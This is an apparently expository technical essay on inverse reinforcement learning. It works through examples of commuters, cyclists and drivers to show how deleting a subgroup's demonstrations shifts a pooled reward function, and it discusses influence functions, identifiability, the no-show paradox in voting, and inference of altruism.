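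IRLEED and the work on planning horizons assume that everyone shares the same reward, which makes skill and patience easier to estimate. But under this assumption, a minority with different preferences may appear biased, erratic or short-sighted. Someone deciding whether to delete that minority's data needs the analysis to determine whether its members differ in preferences or in skill, and the assumption rules out the first possibility from the start.

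Other data can replace some of these assumptions. An analyst could ask the commuters to reach an address as quickly as possible and count their wrong turnings. Because the goal is known, the analyst can estimate each person's temperature from these errors and use it to interpret their ordinary trips. If the newcomers missed the slip road as often in this test as on their way to work, that would support the explanation based on skill. But the test takes time and money, and people may drive more carefully when they know their errors are being counted.

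An easier method is to ask people what they meant to do. A commuter might say that she missed the slip road, which the analyst could not tell from her route alone. But the analyst must assume that she is honest and understands her own behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

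## What deleting a subgroup's demonstrations does to a single reward function

An analyst may conclude that some commuters really do want different things from the rest, delete their trips and refit the reward function. Deleting the trips changes the average feature expectations that the fit has to match, which changes the weights.

### How far the average moves

Let p be the removed group's share of the data, μ_G its average feature expectations, μ_R the average for everyone else, and μ the average for all the data. If everyone faces the same roads, then μ = p·μ_G + (1 − p)·μ_R, and rearranging gives

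μ_R − μ = (p/(1 − p))·(μ − μ_G)

Deleting a group's demonstrations moves the average directly away from that group, by p/(1 − p) times the gap between the overall average and the group's, where p is the group's share of the demonstrations. In the running example, the minority supplies a fifth of the trips and takes the motorway 90 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent overall. Deleting the minority changes the average by 0.25 × (0.42 − 0.90) = −0.12, to the majority's share of 0.30.

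The factor grows quickly with p, from about 0.01 for a group with 1 per cent of the data to 1 for a group with half of it and 4 for a group with 80 per cent. Because p is the group's share of trips, not of people, deleting the same fifth of the people lowers the motorway's share from 63 to 30 per cent in the earlier variant where members of the minority recorded five times as many trips each.

An analyst who doesn't know who will ask to leave can still put an upper limit on the effect of deletions in simple cases. Meir (2025) points out in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* that a candidate with 60 per cent support still wins an election if at most 8 per cent of voters abstain, whoever they are. Similarly, the pooled weight on the motorway stays negative as long as the motorway's share is below one half. Even if every deleted trip used the river road, the analyst would have to delete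 more than 16 per cent of the data to raise the motorway's share from 42 per cent to above one half. With several features there is no such simple limit, because each weight also depends on the averages of the other features.

### From the average to the weights

When the weights change slightly, the model's predicted feature expectations change by the covariance matrix of the features, Σ, multiplied by the change in the weights (at λ = 1). The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature across the choices that the fitted model predicts, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. To find the change in the weights that produces a given change in the average, we reverse the multiplication:

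Δw ≈ Σ⁻¹·(p/(1 − p))·(μ − μ_G)

This holds for a single choice from a finite menu, and for longer trips if every action has one possible outcome and there is no discounting. When outcomes depend on chance, the matrix includes only the variation that comes from the demonstrators' choices, so a feature that varies only by chance adds no information to the fit.

In the running example, Σ is the single number 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.244, and the predicted change in the weight is −0.12/0.244 ≈ −0.49. The exact change, from −0.32 to −0.85, is −0.52. The formula slightly underestimates the size of the change because it treats the variance as fixed. The variance actually shrinks to 0.21 as the motorway's share falls to 0.30, so the same change in the share requires a larger change in the weight.

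The deletion formula is related to the influence function, an older statistical tool that estimates the effect of deleting data without a refit. The influence function measures how fast the weights start to change as the group's influence is reduced, and extrapolates that rate to complete removal. For a group, it uses p where the deletion formula uses p/(1 − p). *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compares the influence function with a one-step Newton approximation, which uses the curvature of the remaining data instead of the full data. In this model, the Newton step is the same as the deletion formula. The table shows the predicted and exact changes in the motorway's weight.

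| | Deleting the minority (20%) | Deleting the majority (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.39 | +0.39 |
| One Newton step | −0.49 | +1.97 |
| Full refit | −0.52 | +2.52 |

The two influence estimates are equal and opposite because the fitting loop stops where the two groups' pulls on the weight cancel. Each group's estimate is the sum of its members' estimates, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that such a sum cannot capture interactions among the deleted examples. Each deletion reduces the group's share of the data and makes each trip outside the group count for more. Ignoring these changes makes the estimate for the majority too small by a factor of more than six.

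Koh and colleagues found that influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removing a group from a logistic regression's training data, but ranked groups well by the size of their effect. They also constructed counterexamples, so neither pattern is guaranteed. The method is less reliable for reward functions that are large neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports fairly accurate group estimates for small networks and poor ones for large networks. Robotics researchers nevertheless use influence functions to choose training data, as Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) do in *CUPID*, because refitting after every possible deletion would take too much computation.

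A full refit avoids these approximations, but comparing it with the original fit is meaningful only if both have converged. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that some existing algorithms learn worse rewards because they follow only approximate gradients. With such an algorithm, part of the difference between the two sets of weights may come from the solver.

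### Changes in weights on which the groups agreed

Deleting a group's demonstrations can change the weight on a feature even if that group chose options with the feature as often as everyone else did. Suppose all commuters choose among an ordinary road, a busy riverside road, and a quiet riverside road. One feature is whether the road is beside the river, and another is whether it is quiet. An analyst deletes a group that supplied a third of the trips.

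| | Ordinary road | Busy river road | Quiet river road | River weight | Quiet weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed third | 10% | 50% | 40% | 1.61 | −0.22 |
| Everyone else | 40% | 20% | 40% | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pooled | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0.29 |

Both groups took the quiet road on 40 per cent of trips, so the deletion doesn't change the average for quietness. But the weight on quietness rises from 0.29 to 0.69 because all quiet roads in this example are beside the river, which gives the two features a positive covariance of 0.12 (the off-diagonal entries of Σ). The deletion lowers the weight on the river, which on its own would reduce the predicted share of trips on the quiet river road. The fit raises the weight on quietness to keep that share at 40 per cent.

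The variances are 0.21 for the river and 0.24 for quietness, and the average for the river falls by 0.1. Inverting Σ in the formula gives changes of −0.67 in the river weight and +0.33 in the quiet weight. The exact changes are −0.69 and +0.41.

This is weight transfer from one feature to another. The removed group's underlying weight on quietness was −0.22 and the remaining commuters' was 0.69, so the new weight describes the remaining commuters correctly. An analyst who looked only at the averages would not expect the transfer, because both groups collected the same amount of quietness.

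Deleting a subgroup's demonstrations can also change the weight on a feature that everyone values equally. Suppose every commuter has a weight of 1 on quietness, but half have a weight of +2 on the river and half have −2. They choose between a quiet river road and an ordinary road on half of their trips, and between a busy river road and a quiet inland road on the other half. Averaged over both groups, commuters choose the quiet road 61 per cent of the time in each kind of choice. The pooled reward therefore has a weight of 0 on the river and 0.45 on quietness. After the analyst deletes the river lovers' demonstrations, the weights are −2 on the river and 1 on quietness.

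Here the deletion formula predicts no change in the quiet weight, because Σ has no off-diagonal entries at the pooled weights. The weight rises anyway because the logit function is nonlinear. In the pooled model, opposite tastes for the river look like random choice, which shrinks every weight. Deleting the river lovers' demonstrations removes this apparent randomness, so the rise doesn't mean that they cared less about quietness.

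### A deletion that removes half a preference

In the examples so far, the data left after a deletion determine every weight, but they would leave at least one undetermined if the remaining commuters never faced the choice that would reveal what they want.

Suppose the commuters live in two districts. In the north, people choose between a busy river road, with features (1, 0) for river and quietness, and an ordinary road, with features (0, 0). In the south, the only river road is also quiet, so people choose between (1, 1) and (0, 0). People in both districts take the river road 80 per cent of the time. The southerners care only about quietness, but nobody has recorded that.

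Fitting the northern trips requires a river weight of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and fitting the southern trips requires the two weights to add up to 1.39. The pooled weights are therefore (1.39, 0), whatever the group sizes. This reward predicts everyone's recorded choices perfectly, but it is wrong about everything the southerners want.

Now the northerners withdraw and the analyst deletes their trips. The remaining trips determine only the sum of the weights, so (1.39, 0), (0, 1.39) and (5, −3.61) fit equally well. Analysts commonly add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which selects the smallest weights that fit, here (0.69, 0.69). The last two columns below show predictions for choices the southerners never faced.

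| | River weight | Quiet weight | Busy river road over ordinary | Quiet inland road over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Refit without the north | 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% | 67% |
| Southerners' true weights | 0 | 1.39 | 50% | 80% |

Half of the northerners' preference for the river remains in the reward function, and the other half is now assigned to quietness. Given a new choice between a busy river road and an ordinary one, the planner predicts that 67 per cent of the southerners will take the river road, when in fact they are indifferent. All the northern data has been removed, and the remaining preference arises because the southerners' only river road was also quiet, not because they share any taste with the northerners.

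The analyst could not have discovered this from the trips either. If the southerners really had loved the river and cared nothing for quietness, the recorded choices would have been the same, both before and after the deletion. The pooled reward would then have been right about everyone, and the same refit, instead of being a partial removal, would have replaced a correct reward with a wrong one.

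The size of the residual also depends on choices that seem purely technical. Suppose the analyst records a quiet road as 2 instead of 1. The river weight plus twice the quiet weight must now equal 1.39, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are 0.28 and 0.55. The residual falls from a half to a fifth, and the predicted share for the busy river road falls from 67 to 57 per cent. With the original coding, a penalty on the weights' absolute values instead of their squares would not choose between the possible splits, as long as neither weight is negative.

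The learned weights also depend on where the loop starts. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the log-likelihood of maximum-entropy IRL is concave, so the loop can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one. But a concave function can reach its maximum at many points, and here it does so at every pair of weights that adds up to 1.39. If the analyst restarts the loop from zero without any penalty, each step raises both weights equally and the loop ends at (0.69, 0.69). If the analyst continues from the old weights to save time, the weights don't change, because (1.39, 0) already predicts the southern trips perfectly. The reward function then keeps the northerners' preference in full, even though the loop has converged on data that contains none of their trips.

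Influence functions fail here in a similar way. Because the pooled reward fits the northerners' trips, those trips exert no pull on the weights, and with a negligible penalty the influence function predicts that deleting them will change nothing. That prediction is accurate for deleting any one northerner, or even 99 per cent of them, since a few northern trips are enough to keep the river weight at 1.39 if the penalty is small enough. The weights jump only when the last northern trip is deleted. Koh and colleagues warn of clusters like this, where removing all the points changes the result far more than removing any one would suggest. Their Newton step gives the right answer of (0.69, 0.69) because it accounts for the fact that the remaining data can't separate the two features.

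A Bayesian method would at least show the analyst that the remaining trips don't settle the river weight. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior for the river weight after the deletion has mean 0.69 and standard deviation 0.71, so both 0 and 1.39 are within one standard deviation of the mean. Checking the refit's predictions against the remaining trips would not reveal this, because all the candidate weights give the same predictions for those trips.

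### Whether people can gain from being deleted

People who ask an analyst to delete their data might expect the resulting policy to serve them less well. Under some conditions, it will provably serve them no better than before.

Assume that everyone faces the same roads from the same starting points, that the removed people share the weights w_G, and that they act optimally for those weights. Before and after the deletion, the planner follows a policy that matches the average feature expectations of the data it has. Because rewards are linear, the removed group values these policies at

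before: w_G·μ = p·w_G·μ_G + (1 − p)·w_G·μ_R

after: w_G·μ_R

Subtracting the first from the second gives a change of −p·(w_G·μ_G − w_G·μ_R). The removed people could have obtained w_G·μ_R by copying a randomly chosen member of the remaining group. They acted optimally, so w_G·μ_G, which they did obtain, is at least as large, and the change is zero or negative. The proof extends the result that Noothigattu and colleagues use to defend pooling.

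The proof requires only that the removed people's behaviour serves their own preferences at least as well as the others' behaviour would, so their choices needn't be perfect. The motorway minority meets this condition, and deleting its demonstrations lowers the policy's value for its members from 0.92 to 0.66 per trip. The newcomers who wanted the motorway but kept missing the slip road don't meet it, and deleting their demonstrations moves the policy further towards the motorway, as they wanted.

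The shared weights matter because a group of people who disagree can gain from being deleted together, though no optimal demonstrator can gain from being deleted alone. Suppose three commuters contribute equal data, and one always takes the motorway, one the river road and one a mixed route. The motorway commuter values the motorway at 1, the mixed route at 0.9 and the river road at 0. The river road commuter has the motorway and river road values swapped. The matched policy uses each route a third of the time, which gives each of these two an average value of 0.63. If both are deleted, the policy always takes the mixed route and each gets 0.9. If only one is deleted, that person's value falls to 0.45.

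### The no-show paradox

Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, call the corresponding property of voting rules participation. A rule satisfies it if voting never leaves a person worse off than abstaining. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) traces the property to Fishburn and Brams, who showed that a common voting rule violates it and named the result the no-show paradox.

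That rule is the single transferable vote. With one seat to fill, it repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Take 100 voters and three candidates:

| First choice | Voters | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 32 | Centre |
| Centre | 29 | 19 prefer Right, 10 prefer Left |
| Right | 39 | Centre |

Centre is eliminated first, and Right then beats Left by 58 to 42. If eight of Left's supporters had stayed at home, Left would have been eliminated first with 24 votes. All 24 would have gone to Centre, who would have beaten Right by 53 to 39. The eight prefer Centre to Right, so they got a worse result by voting.

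Other voting rules also produce this paradox. Many theorists want a rule to elect any candidate who would beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. Moulin proved that no such rule satisfies participation once there are at least four candidates and 25 voters. Brandt and colleagues used automated theorem proving to lower the number of voters to 12, and constructed a rule that satisfies both requirements for up to 11.

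How often the paradox occurs depends on the voting rule and the pattern of preferences. *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) studies voters and candidates arranged on a single line, such as left to right. In that setting, rules that always elect the head-to-head winner avoid the paradox, but the single transferable vote is highly vulnerable to it. Voters at the extremes are the most likely to gain by abstaining, and the risk rises with the number of candidates.

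Pooling demonstrations involves no elimination rounds, so it avoids the paradox in the original environment. Each person's trips pull the average towards what that person did, whatever the others do. The closest voting rule is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite. Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, discusses a generalisation of this rule for voters with tied preferences. Brandl and colleagues had proved that the generalisation satisfies the strongest form of participation, which means that joining makes a voter strictly better off whenever they would prefer some other outcome to the result without them.

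A similar result holds for rewards fitted to pairwise comparisons. Mohsin notes that under rules that award points by rank, including the Borda count, a group cannot get a winner they all prefer by abstaining. When Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem applies, the reward fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, so deleting annotators cannot replace the top option with one that all the deleted annotators prefer.

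Guaranteeing that people don't lose by taking part is weaker than guaranteeing that they can't gain by lying. In the original environment, matching the average gives both guarantees, since demonstrators who act optimally for their true weights already contribute the trips they value most. Methods that optimise a fitted reward don't protect against lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single person who misreports preferences can substantially distort the policies that existing RLHF methods learn. It also proves that any method immune to such lying must, with k people, perform k times worse than the optimal policy.

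### How the guarantee fails in a new environment

An election chooses only among the candidates on the ballot, but IRL is attractive largely because a reward function learned from one set of roads can guide decisions about others. The participation result no longer holds for this use.

Suppose commuters choose among an ordinary road, a busy road that follows the river all the way, and a quiet road that follows the river half the way. The roads' river and quietness features are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Half of the data comes from a group with weights of 4 on the river and 1 on quietness. Its members value the three roads at 0, 4 and 3, so they always take the busy river road. The other commuters take the ordinary road on 40 per cent of trips, the busy river road on 20 per cent and the quiet road on 40 per cent.

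| | River weight | Quiet weight | Removed group's value, same roads | Removed group's value, new district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 1.10 | −0.55 | 3.0 | 0.37 |
| After deletion | −0.69 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.59 |

On the original roads, the deletion lowers the policy's value to the removed group by a third, as the proof implies. The new district has no river, and commuters there choose only between a quiet road and an ordinary one. The maximum-entropy policy takes the quiet road 37 per cent of the time before the deletion and 59 per cent of the time after it, which the removed group prefers. If the planner always takes the road with the higher score, the deletion switches it from the ordinary road to the quiet one, and the group's value rises from 0 to 1.

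The group's own trips had made the planner undervalue quietness, which the group liked. Its members passed over the quiet road because they wanted more river, but the pooled model, fitted to everyone's trips, could match the small share of trips on the quiet road only by giving quietness a negative weight. Unlike in the example of the two districts, the data here determines both weights before and after the deletion, so a better penalty or more trips would not help. The failure comes from fitting one reward to people with different preferences and then using it where the balance of features is different.

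Deleting a group's demonstrations to stop it from influencing the planner can therefore give the group more of what it wants somewhere else. It can also give the people whose demonstrations remain less of what they want. In the example of the two districts, if the southerners had really loved the river, deleting the northerners' demonstrations would have halved a weight that benefited the southerners.

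### When deletion is clean

A refit recovers the remaining demonstrators' own weights, whatever the deleted people did, if two conditions hold. First, the features must vary separately enough in the remaining data for Σ, calculated without the deleted trips, to have an inverse. Second, the model must be correct for the remaining people, meaning they share one reward, the feature list contains everything they care about, and the analyst has the right temperature, discount factor and transition probabilities.

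An invertible Σ rules out flat ridges, so the log-likelihood has a single peak. If the model is correct and there is unlimited data, the remaining demonstrators' true weights reproduce their average behaviour exactly, so the peak is at those weights. The loop's starting point then doesn't affect the result.

"Separately" means that no combination of features stays fixed across all the choices the remaining people faced, though the features can still be correlated. The south failed this condition because river minus quietness was always zero there. A few trips that break the pattern can be enough. Suppose the southerners recorded 1,000 trips, and on 50 of them they chose between a busy river road and an ordinary one. Being indifferent, they would take each about half the time, so the standard error of the river weight would be about 1/√(50 × 0.25) ≈ 0.28. That is small enough to make a residual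 of 0.69 unlikely, but not a residual of 0.3.

With limited data, the penalty can also affect the result of a deletion. Koh and colleagues' formula, like much standard software, adds a fixed penalty to the total error over all data points. With fewer points, the same penalty pulls the weights more strongly towards zero, even if the deleted people were no different from the rest. Scaling the penalty with the amount of data prevents this.

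If the people who remain don't share one reward, the refit produces another pooled reward with the same distortions as the original. In the earlier example where everyone had a weight of 1 on quietness, an analyst who deleted people at random would keep both people who love the river and people who hate it, and the fitted weight on quietness would stay at 0.45.

An analyst can check the first condition before deleting anything, by calculating Σ from the trips that would remain and looking for combinations of features with almost no variance. If there are any, the analyst can collect choices that separate those features. Gleave and Toyer point out that asking people to compare options can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave, though this takes more mental effort from the people asked. The useful question for the southerners would be whether they prefer a busy road beside the river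 to an ordinary road.

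## Why the remaining demonstrators can carry the removed preference

Even a refit that uses none of the removed demonstrators' data can recover the preference the analyst wanted to remove, because the remaining demonstrators' behaviour may support it. They may want some of the same things as the people who were removed, or do the same things for other reasons. Some may be reacting to those people or looking after them, and some may belong to the same group without the analyst knowing.

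### Motives that others share

An analyst usually notices a subgroup because its members want something strongly, but other people may want the same thing less strongly. Suppose commuters choose between a quiet road and an ordinary one, and five groups of equal size have weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on quietness. Together they take the quiet road on 71 per cent of trips, which gives a pooled weight of 0.90. If the analyst deletes the group with a weight of 2, the share falls to 67 per cent and the pooled weight to 0.70, more than three quarters of its original value. Deleting the group with a weight of 1.5 as well lowers the pooled weight to 0.48.

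This residual preference is accurate, because most of the remaining people do like quiet roads. *Accommodating exogenous variable and decision rule heterogeneity in discrete choice models* divides real cyclists into four segments that choose routes differently, and finds that traffic volume influences three of them. Deleting any one of those three would likewise leave the dislike of traffic in the other two.

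Whether the residual matters depends on why the analyst deleted the data. If the keenest fifth withdrew their consent, the planner has learned about quietness only from people who agreed to take part, but it can still predict something about those who left. *Data for IRL*, a research summary posted online, points out that people's values are often similar, so an analyst with few trajectories from one person can fill the gap with other people's. This also works for someone with no trajectories left. The refitted model predicts that an enthusiast whose data was deleted would take the quiet road 67 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 88 per cent.

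If the analyst was trying to keep a preference for speeding out of the planner, the same result is a problem, because milder speeders are still in the data and deleting them too would remove many ordinary drivers.

### Means that look like ends

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL method might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she only wants to avoid the flu. He proposes dividing the value of an outcome o into its value in itself, r(o), and its effect on other outcomes x_i that the person cares about:

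V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i)

In the simplest version, the impact is how much o raises the probability of x, multiplied by how much better x is than its absence. Suppose the vaccine cuts Miriam's risk of flu from 10 to 4 per cent, and staying well is worth 50 more to her than falling ill. Vaccination is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 to her, all of it instrumental. If she became immune in some other way, vaccination would be worth nothing to her, but a model that gives it a reward of 3 would still predict that she gets the injection.

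De Font-Reaulx blames the use of utility functions, which record how much Miriam values being vaccinated but not why. This criticism is overstated for sequential IRL. Its Q values include later rewards, so a reward for staying well can explain the vaccination if the states record whether she falls ill. The method fails when the states leave out something that links the means to the end, or when the recording stops too early.

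*Data for IRL* describes a task in which an agent has to fetch a key from one corner before it can open a chest in another. When no feature recorded whether the agent held the key, maximum-entropy IRL placed rewards along the agent's path. The causal version did much better on this task, though it doesn't solve the general problem of missing features.

Predictive accuracy may not expose such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could be less accurate if a few of its details are wrong.

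Now suppose two fifths of commuters take the river road on 90 per cent of trips because they love the river. The rest take it on 70 per cent of trips because it passes a bakery, which isn't in the feature list. The pooled weight on the river is 1.27. After the analyst deletes the river lovers, the weight is still 0.85, although nobody left cares about the river.

Here the residual describes behaviour correctly but is wrong about motives. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that in imitation learning the inferred preferences don't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as they help reproduce the behaviour. A planner for the same roads can therefore keep the weight while the bakery stays open, but in another town it would send people who want bread along a river. Adding a bakery feature would help only if some recorded trips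 separated the bakery from the river, such as trips on days when the bakery was shut.

Short records cause a related problem. Steinhardt and Evans point out that analysts often have brief snapshots of many people rather than long records of a few. Two people in such data may behave differently because they have different plans, or because they have reached different stages of the same plan. Suppose that in one week of data from a university, final-year students study every evening and second-year students don't. Deleting the final-year students appears to remove a taste for studying. But the second-year students will study every evening when their own exams approach, and a model refitted to their later data will show the same taste.

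### People who adapt to the removed group

Suppose cyclists choose between a direct road and a longer lane. They would take the direct road on 70 per cent of trips if it were calm, but fast drivers use it, so the cyclists take it on 20 per cent. The drivers take it on 90 per cent of their trips. If both groups supply equal amounts of data, the direct road's share of the pooled trips is 55 per cent and its pooled weight is 0.20.

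The analyst then deletes the drivers' records, and the inferred weight on the direct road falls to −1.39. The cyclists now appear to dislike the road, although their actual weights are +0.85 on the road and −2.23 on fast drivers. The cyclists' records still reflect the effect of the drivers' preference, but the model's states describe only the roads and not who else is on them, so that effect is counted as a dislike of the road.

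The refitted weight correctly predicts what cyclists do in a city with these drivers. But the model has the wrong cause for their behaviour, so its predictions would be wrong if the drivers were gone. If the city slowed the traffic, cyclists would take the direct road on 70 per cent of trips, and the model would still predict 20 per cent. Refitting the model after deleting drivers from the data therefore doesn't show what would happen if they were removed from the road.

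There is good evidence that cyclists react to traffic. Foster, Panter and Wareham (2011), in *Assessing the impact of road traffic on cycling for leisure*, studied 13,927 people in Norfolk, England. The odds of leisure cycling were less than half as high where the wider area around the home had more traffic. People who like cycling may also choose to live in quieter places, so traffic may not explain the whole difference. *Understanding Potential Exposure of Bicyclists on Roadways to Traffic-Related Air Pollution* adds that studies often, but not always, find that traffic and high speeds deter cyclists.

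A traffic-calming scheme in Glasgow changed drivers' behaviour without altering anyone's records. According to *Systematic literature review of built environment effects on physical activity*, the city installed five sets of speed cushions, two zebra crossings and some parking bays on the main road through a housing estate. Of 244 residents surveyed afterwards, 20 per cent said they walked more in the area because of the scheme, and 3.8 per cent said they cycled more. The survey had no control group and relied on people's memories, but it provided information that deleting drivers' records could not have.

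This problem arises in IRL studies of cyclists. *Discovering Cyclists' Visual Preferences Through Shared Bike Trajectories and Street View Images* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) fitted one reward function to 15,052 shared-bike trips in Shenzhen. Each state contained the cyclist's position and the proportions of a street photograph taken up by things such as road surface, trees, cars and sky. A photograph may show how many cars were on the street when it was taken, but not how fast cars were going during a trip months later. If cyclists avoided a street because drivers there went fast, the fitted reward function could instead penalize something else that fast streets have in common, such as a wide road surface.

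GPS records alone can't correct this. *Revealed Preference Methods for Studying Bicycle Route Choice*, a systematic review, concludes that these records show which route cyclists prefer but usually not why, and suggests follow-up interviews or surveys. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in driving, where a driver responds to the deceleration of the car in front but the data doesn't record it. Because that deceleration affects both the driver's action and the resulting distance between the cars, standard IRL can produce a policy that performs worse than the driver.

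### Measuring what the records leave out

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much information is missing from the data. In their motivating example, doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time.

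The method first fits one shared reward to the recorded data. It then keeps that reward fixed and finds, for each trajectory, the smallest adjustment to it that makes the actions look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much the demonstrators may have known that isn't in the data.

In a simulated navigation task, a hidden fact determined whether travellers turned left or right at one point. The adjustments raised the accuracy of predictions there from 68 to 99.6 per cent, and their average size was 1.2. With two independent hidden facts, the average size was 2.7. In intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, the average size rose from 5.6 to 13.7 when the researchers hid everything except the time.

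This method could help with the cyclists if fast drivers were on the road only on some days. Cyclists would then behave differently in what looks like the same situation, and the adjustments would show where this happens. If the drivers were there on every recorded trip, the shared reward would explain the cyclists' avoidance of the road as a dislike of it, so the adjustments would stay at zero.

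The adjustments also don't show what is missing. A term added to one trajectory's reward could equally represent a personal taste. Benac and colleagues interpret it as missing information because they assume that the demonstrators are experts with a shared reward. A model with several reward types might fit the same trips by dividing the cyclists into those who like the road and those who hate it. An analyst who deleted the second type would be removing trips made on days with fast traffic, not people with a different preference.

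Removing the drivers wouldn't end their influence immediately either, because cyclists would need time to discover that the road had become calm. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who were still learning about a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions. Under the assumption that the demonstrators' behaviour was stable, the inferred probability of the true reward was barely above its initial 4 per cent even after 181 trajectories, of which the earliest were the most misleading.

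Modelling the demonstrators' learning helped even when the settings were wrong. For one type of learner, the true reward received a probability of at least 20 per cent in most of the settings that Giles and Chan tried. Some learners were more informative than demonstrators with fixed habits because their changes of behaviour revealed what they liked, as when a cyclist tries the calmed road once and then keeps using it.

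### Wishes that enter through someone else's concern

People also act on what others want. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving person i, in a group g of n people, the reward

R_i = r_i + (λ_i/(n−1))·Σ_k r_k

where the sum runs over the other members of the group. Here r_i is the person's intrinsic reward, meaning what they want for themselves, and λ_i is their altruism (λ is a temperature elsewhere). The second term is λ_i times the average intrinsic reward of the others. A person with λ = 0 ignores everyone else, one with λ = 1 cares about the others' welfare as much as their own, and one with a negative λ wants them to do badly.

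Suppose Ana drives to work with Ben as her passenger and takes the river road on 80 per cent of trips. If we ignore discounting, her liking for the river and her concern for Ben's enjoyment must add up to ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. She might love the river and ignore Ben's enjoyment, or she might not care about the river and take that road for him. We could not tell which explanation is right however many trips with Ben we observed.

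On other days she drives Carla, who the analyst knows has no preference between the roads, and takes the river road on 60 per cent of trips. So Ana's own weight on the river is 0.41, and the remaining 0.98 comes from her concern for Ben. When Ben drives Carla, he takes the river road on 88 per cent of trips, which makes his own weight 1.99. Ana's altruism is therefore 0.98/1.99 ≈ 0.49.

The answer depends on knowing that Carla is indifferent. Suppose Ben also takes the river road on 88 per cent of trips with Ana, and Carla takes it on half her trips with either passenger. Another explanation then fits all six pairings of driver and passenger. Ana and Ben both have a weight of 1.99 on the river, but Ana is slightly spiteful (λ ≈ −0.3). Carla loves the river (a weight of 5.2) but dislikes pleasing her passengers so much (λ ≈ −2.6) that she chooses at random.

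Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a condition that rules out such alternatives. They consider n + 1 people who interact in groups of n, and require each person to appear in two groups whose members behave differently enough. The outcome of a person's action depends on what the others do, so changing groups works like changing the environment. Formally, for each person, a matrix built from the transition probabilities they face in the two groups must satisfy a rank condition. Three groups can be enough to meet this condition for everyone. When it is met, the behaviour determines everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

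With only one group, the analyst can identify the intrinsic rewards only up to potential shaping, even if they know everyone's altruism. A second group helps because a shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged with one set of partners generally changes it with another. The car example does not meet the condition because passengers do nothing, so the driver's choice has the same consequences whoever the passenger is.

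The experiments used simulated people. In random games with three players, the best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one, where random guessing would give an error of 1. A second method, which assumed the choice rule that generated the demonstrations, did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040). Having several groups therefore helps most when the analyst is unsure how people choose.

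In a simulated kitchen, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. After observing all three pairs, the method could build a chef a partner with any chosen level of altruism. When the researchers built partners using rewards from an existing method that had seen only one pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes did harm.

Suppose Ben withdraws, and the analyst deletes the trips he drove. Half of Ana's remaining trips are with Ben and half with Carla, so she takes the river road on 70 per cent of them. Ordinary IRL estimates her weight on the river at 0.85, about twice her actual weight, and the difference comes from Ben's wish. Also deleting the trips on which he was a passenger would lower the estimate to 0.41.

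The right deletion depends on what the analyst wants to know. If Ana cares about Ben, his enjoyment is one of the things she wants, so the higher weight correctly describes her average behaviour. But it overstates her own taste for the river, and routes chosen using it would take her that way too often when she drives alone. Deleting Ben completely also removes the evidence needed to separate her own taste from her wish to please him, since only one pair of people is left.

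The model may misdescribe Ana. It assumes that people know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone, but Ana may care about Ben because he is her brother. She may also be following a norm of politeness that lets passengers choose. *Data for IRL* warns that such norms can override people's own values, and suggests detecting this by comparing their behaviour in different contexts.

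### When the analyst guesses who belongs

The analyst may not know who belongs to the group and may have to guess from the trips. In the running example, a fifth of commuters take the motorway on 90 per cent of trips and the rest on 30 per cent. If each commuter has three recorded trips, the analyst might delete everyone who took the motorway on all three. This removes 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of the motorway group and 0.3³ ≈ 3 per cent of the rest. The motorway group still makes up 6.5 per cent of the commuters who remain.

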